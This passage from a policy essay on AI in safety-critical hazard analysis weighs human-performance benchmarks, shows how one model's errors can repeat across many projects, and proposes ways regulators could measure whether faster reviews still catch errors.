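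Sources also disagree about whether to judge AI against human performance. JSP 936 allows a team to argue that AI is acceptable if its risk is no greater than that of the person or technology it replaces. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. In a hypothetical example, fifty analysts each assess the hazards of a similar pump, and each has a 5% chance of overlooking the automatic restart. If they err independently, about 47 or 48 of them will list it, and the others can learn from them. A model used for all fifty analyses might also miss 5% of hazards on average, but if the restart is one of them, it may be missing from every analysis.

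The average is still a useful minimum, since there is little reason to use a tool that does worse than people on ordinary cases. An acceptance authority should also ask how many projects use the same model, and whether anyone on those projects looked for hazards without using it.

Regulators could partly measure how speed affects safety. A regulator could publish the hours experts spent on each review, the number of serious errors they found, and how often they refused an application or demanded new analysis. If reviews became shorter while experts kept finding errors at the same rate in applications of similar quality, the case for speed would be much stronger. If they found fewer, the regulator would need to know whether the applications had improved or the experts had missed more. Planting known errors in a few test applications would help to tell the two apart.
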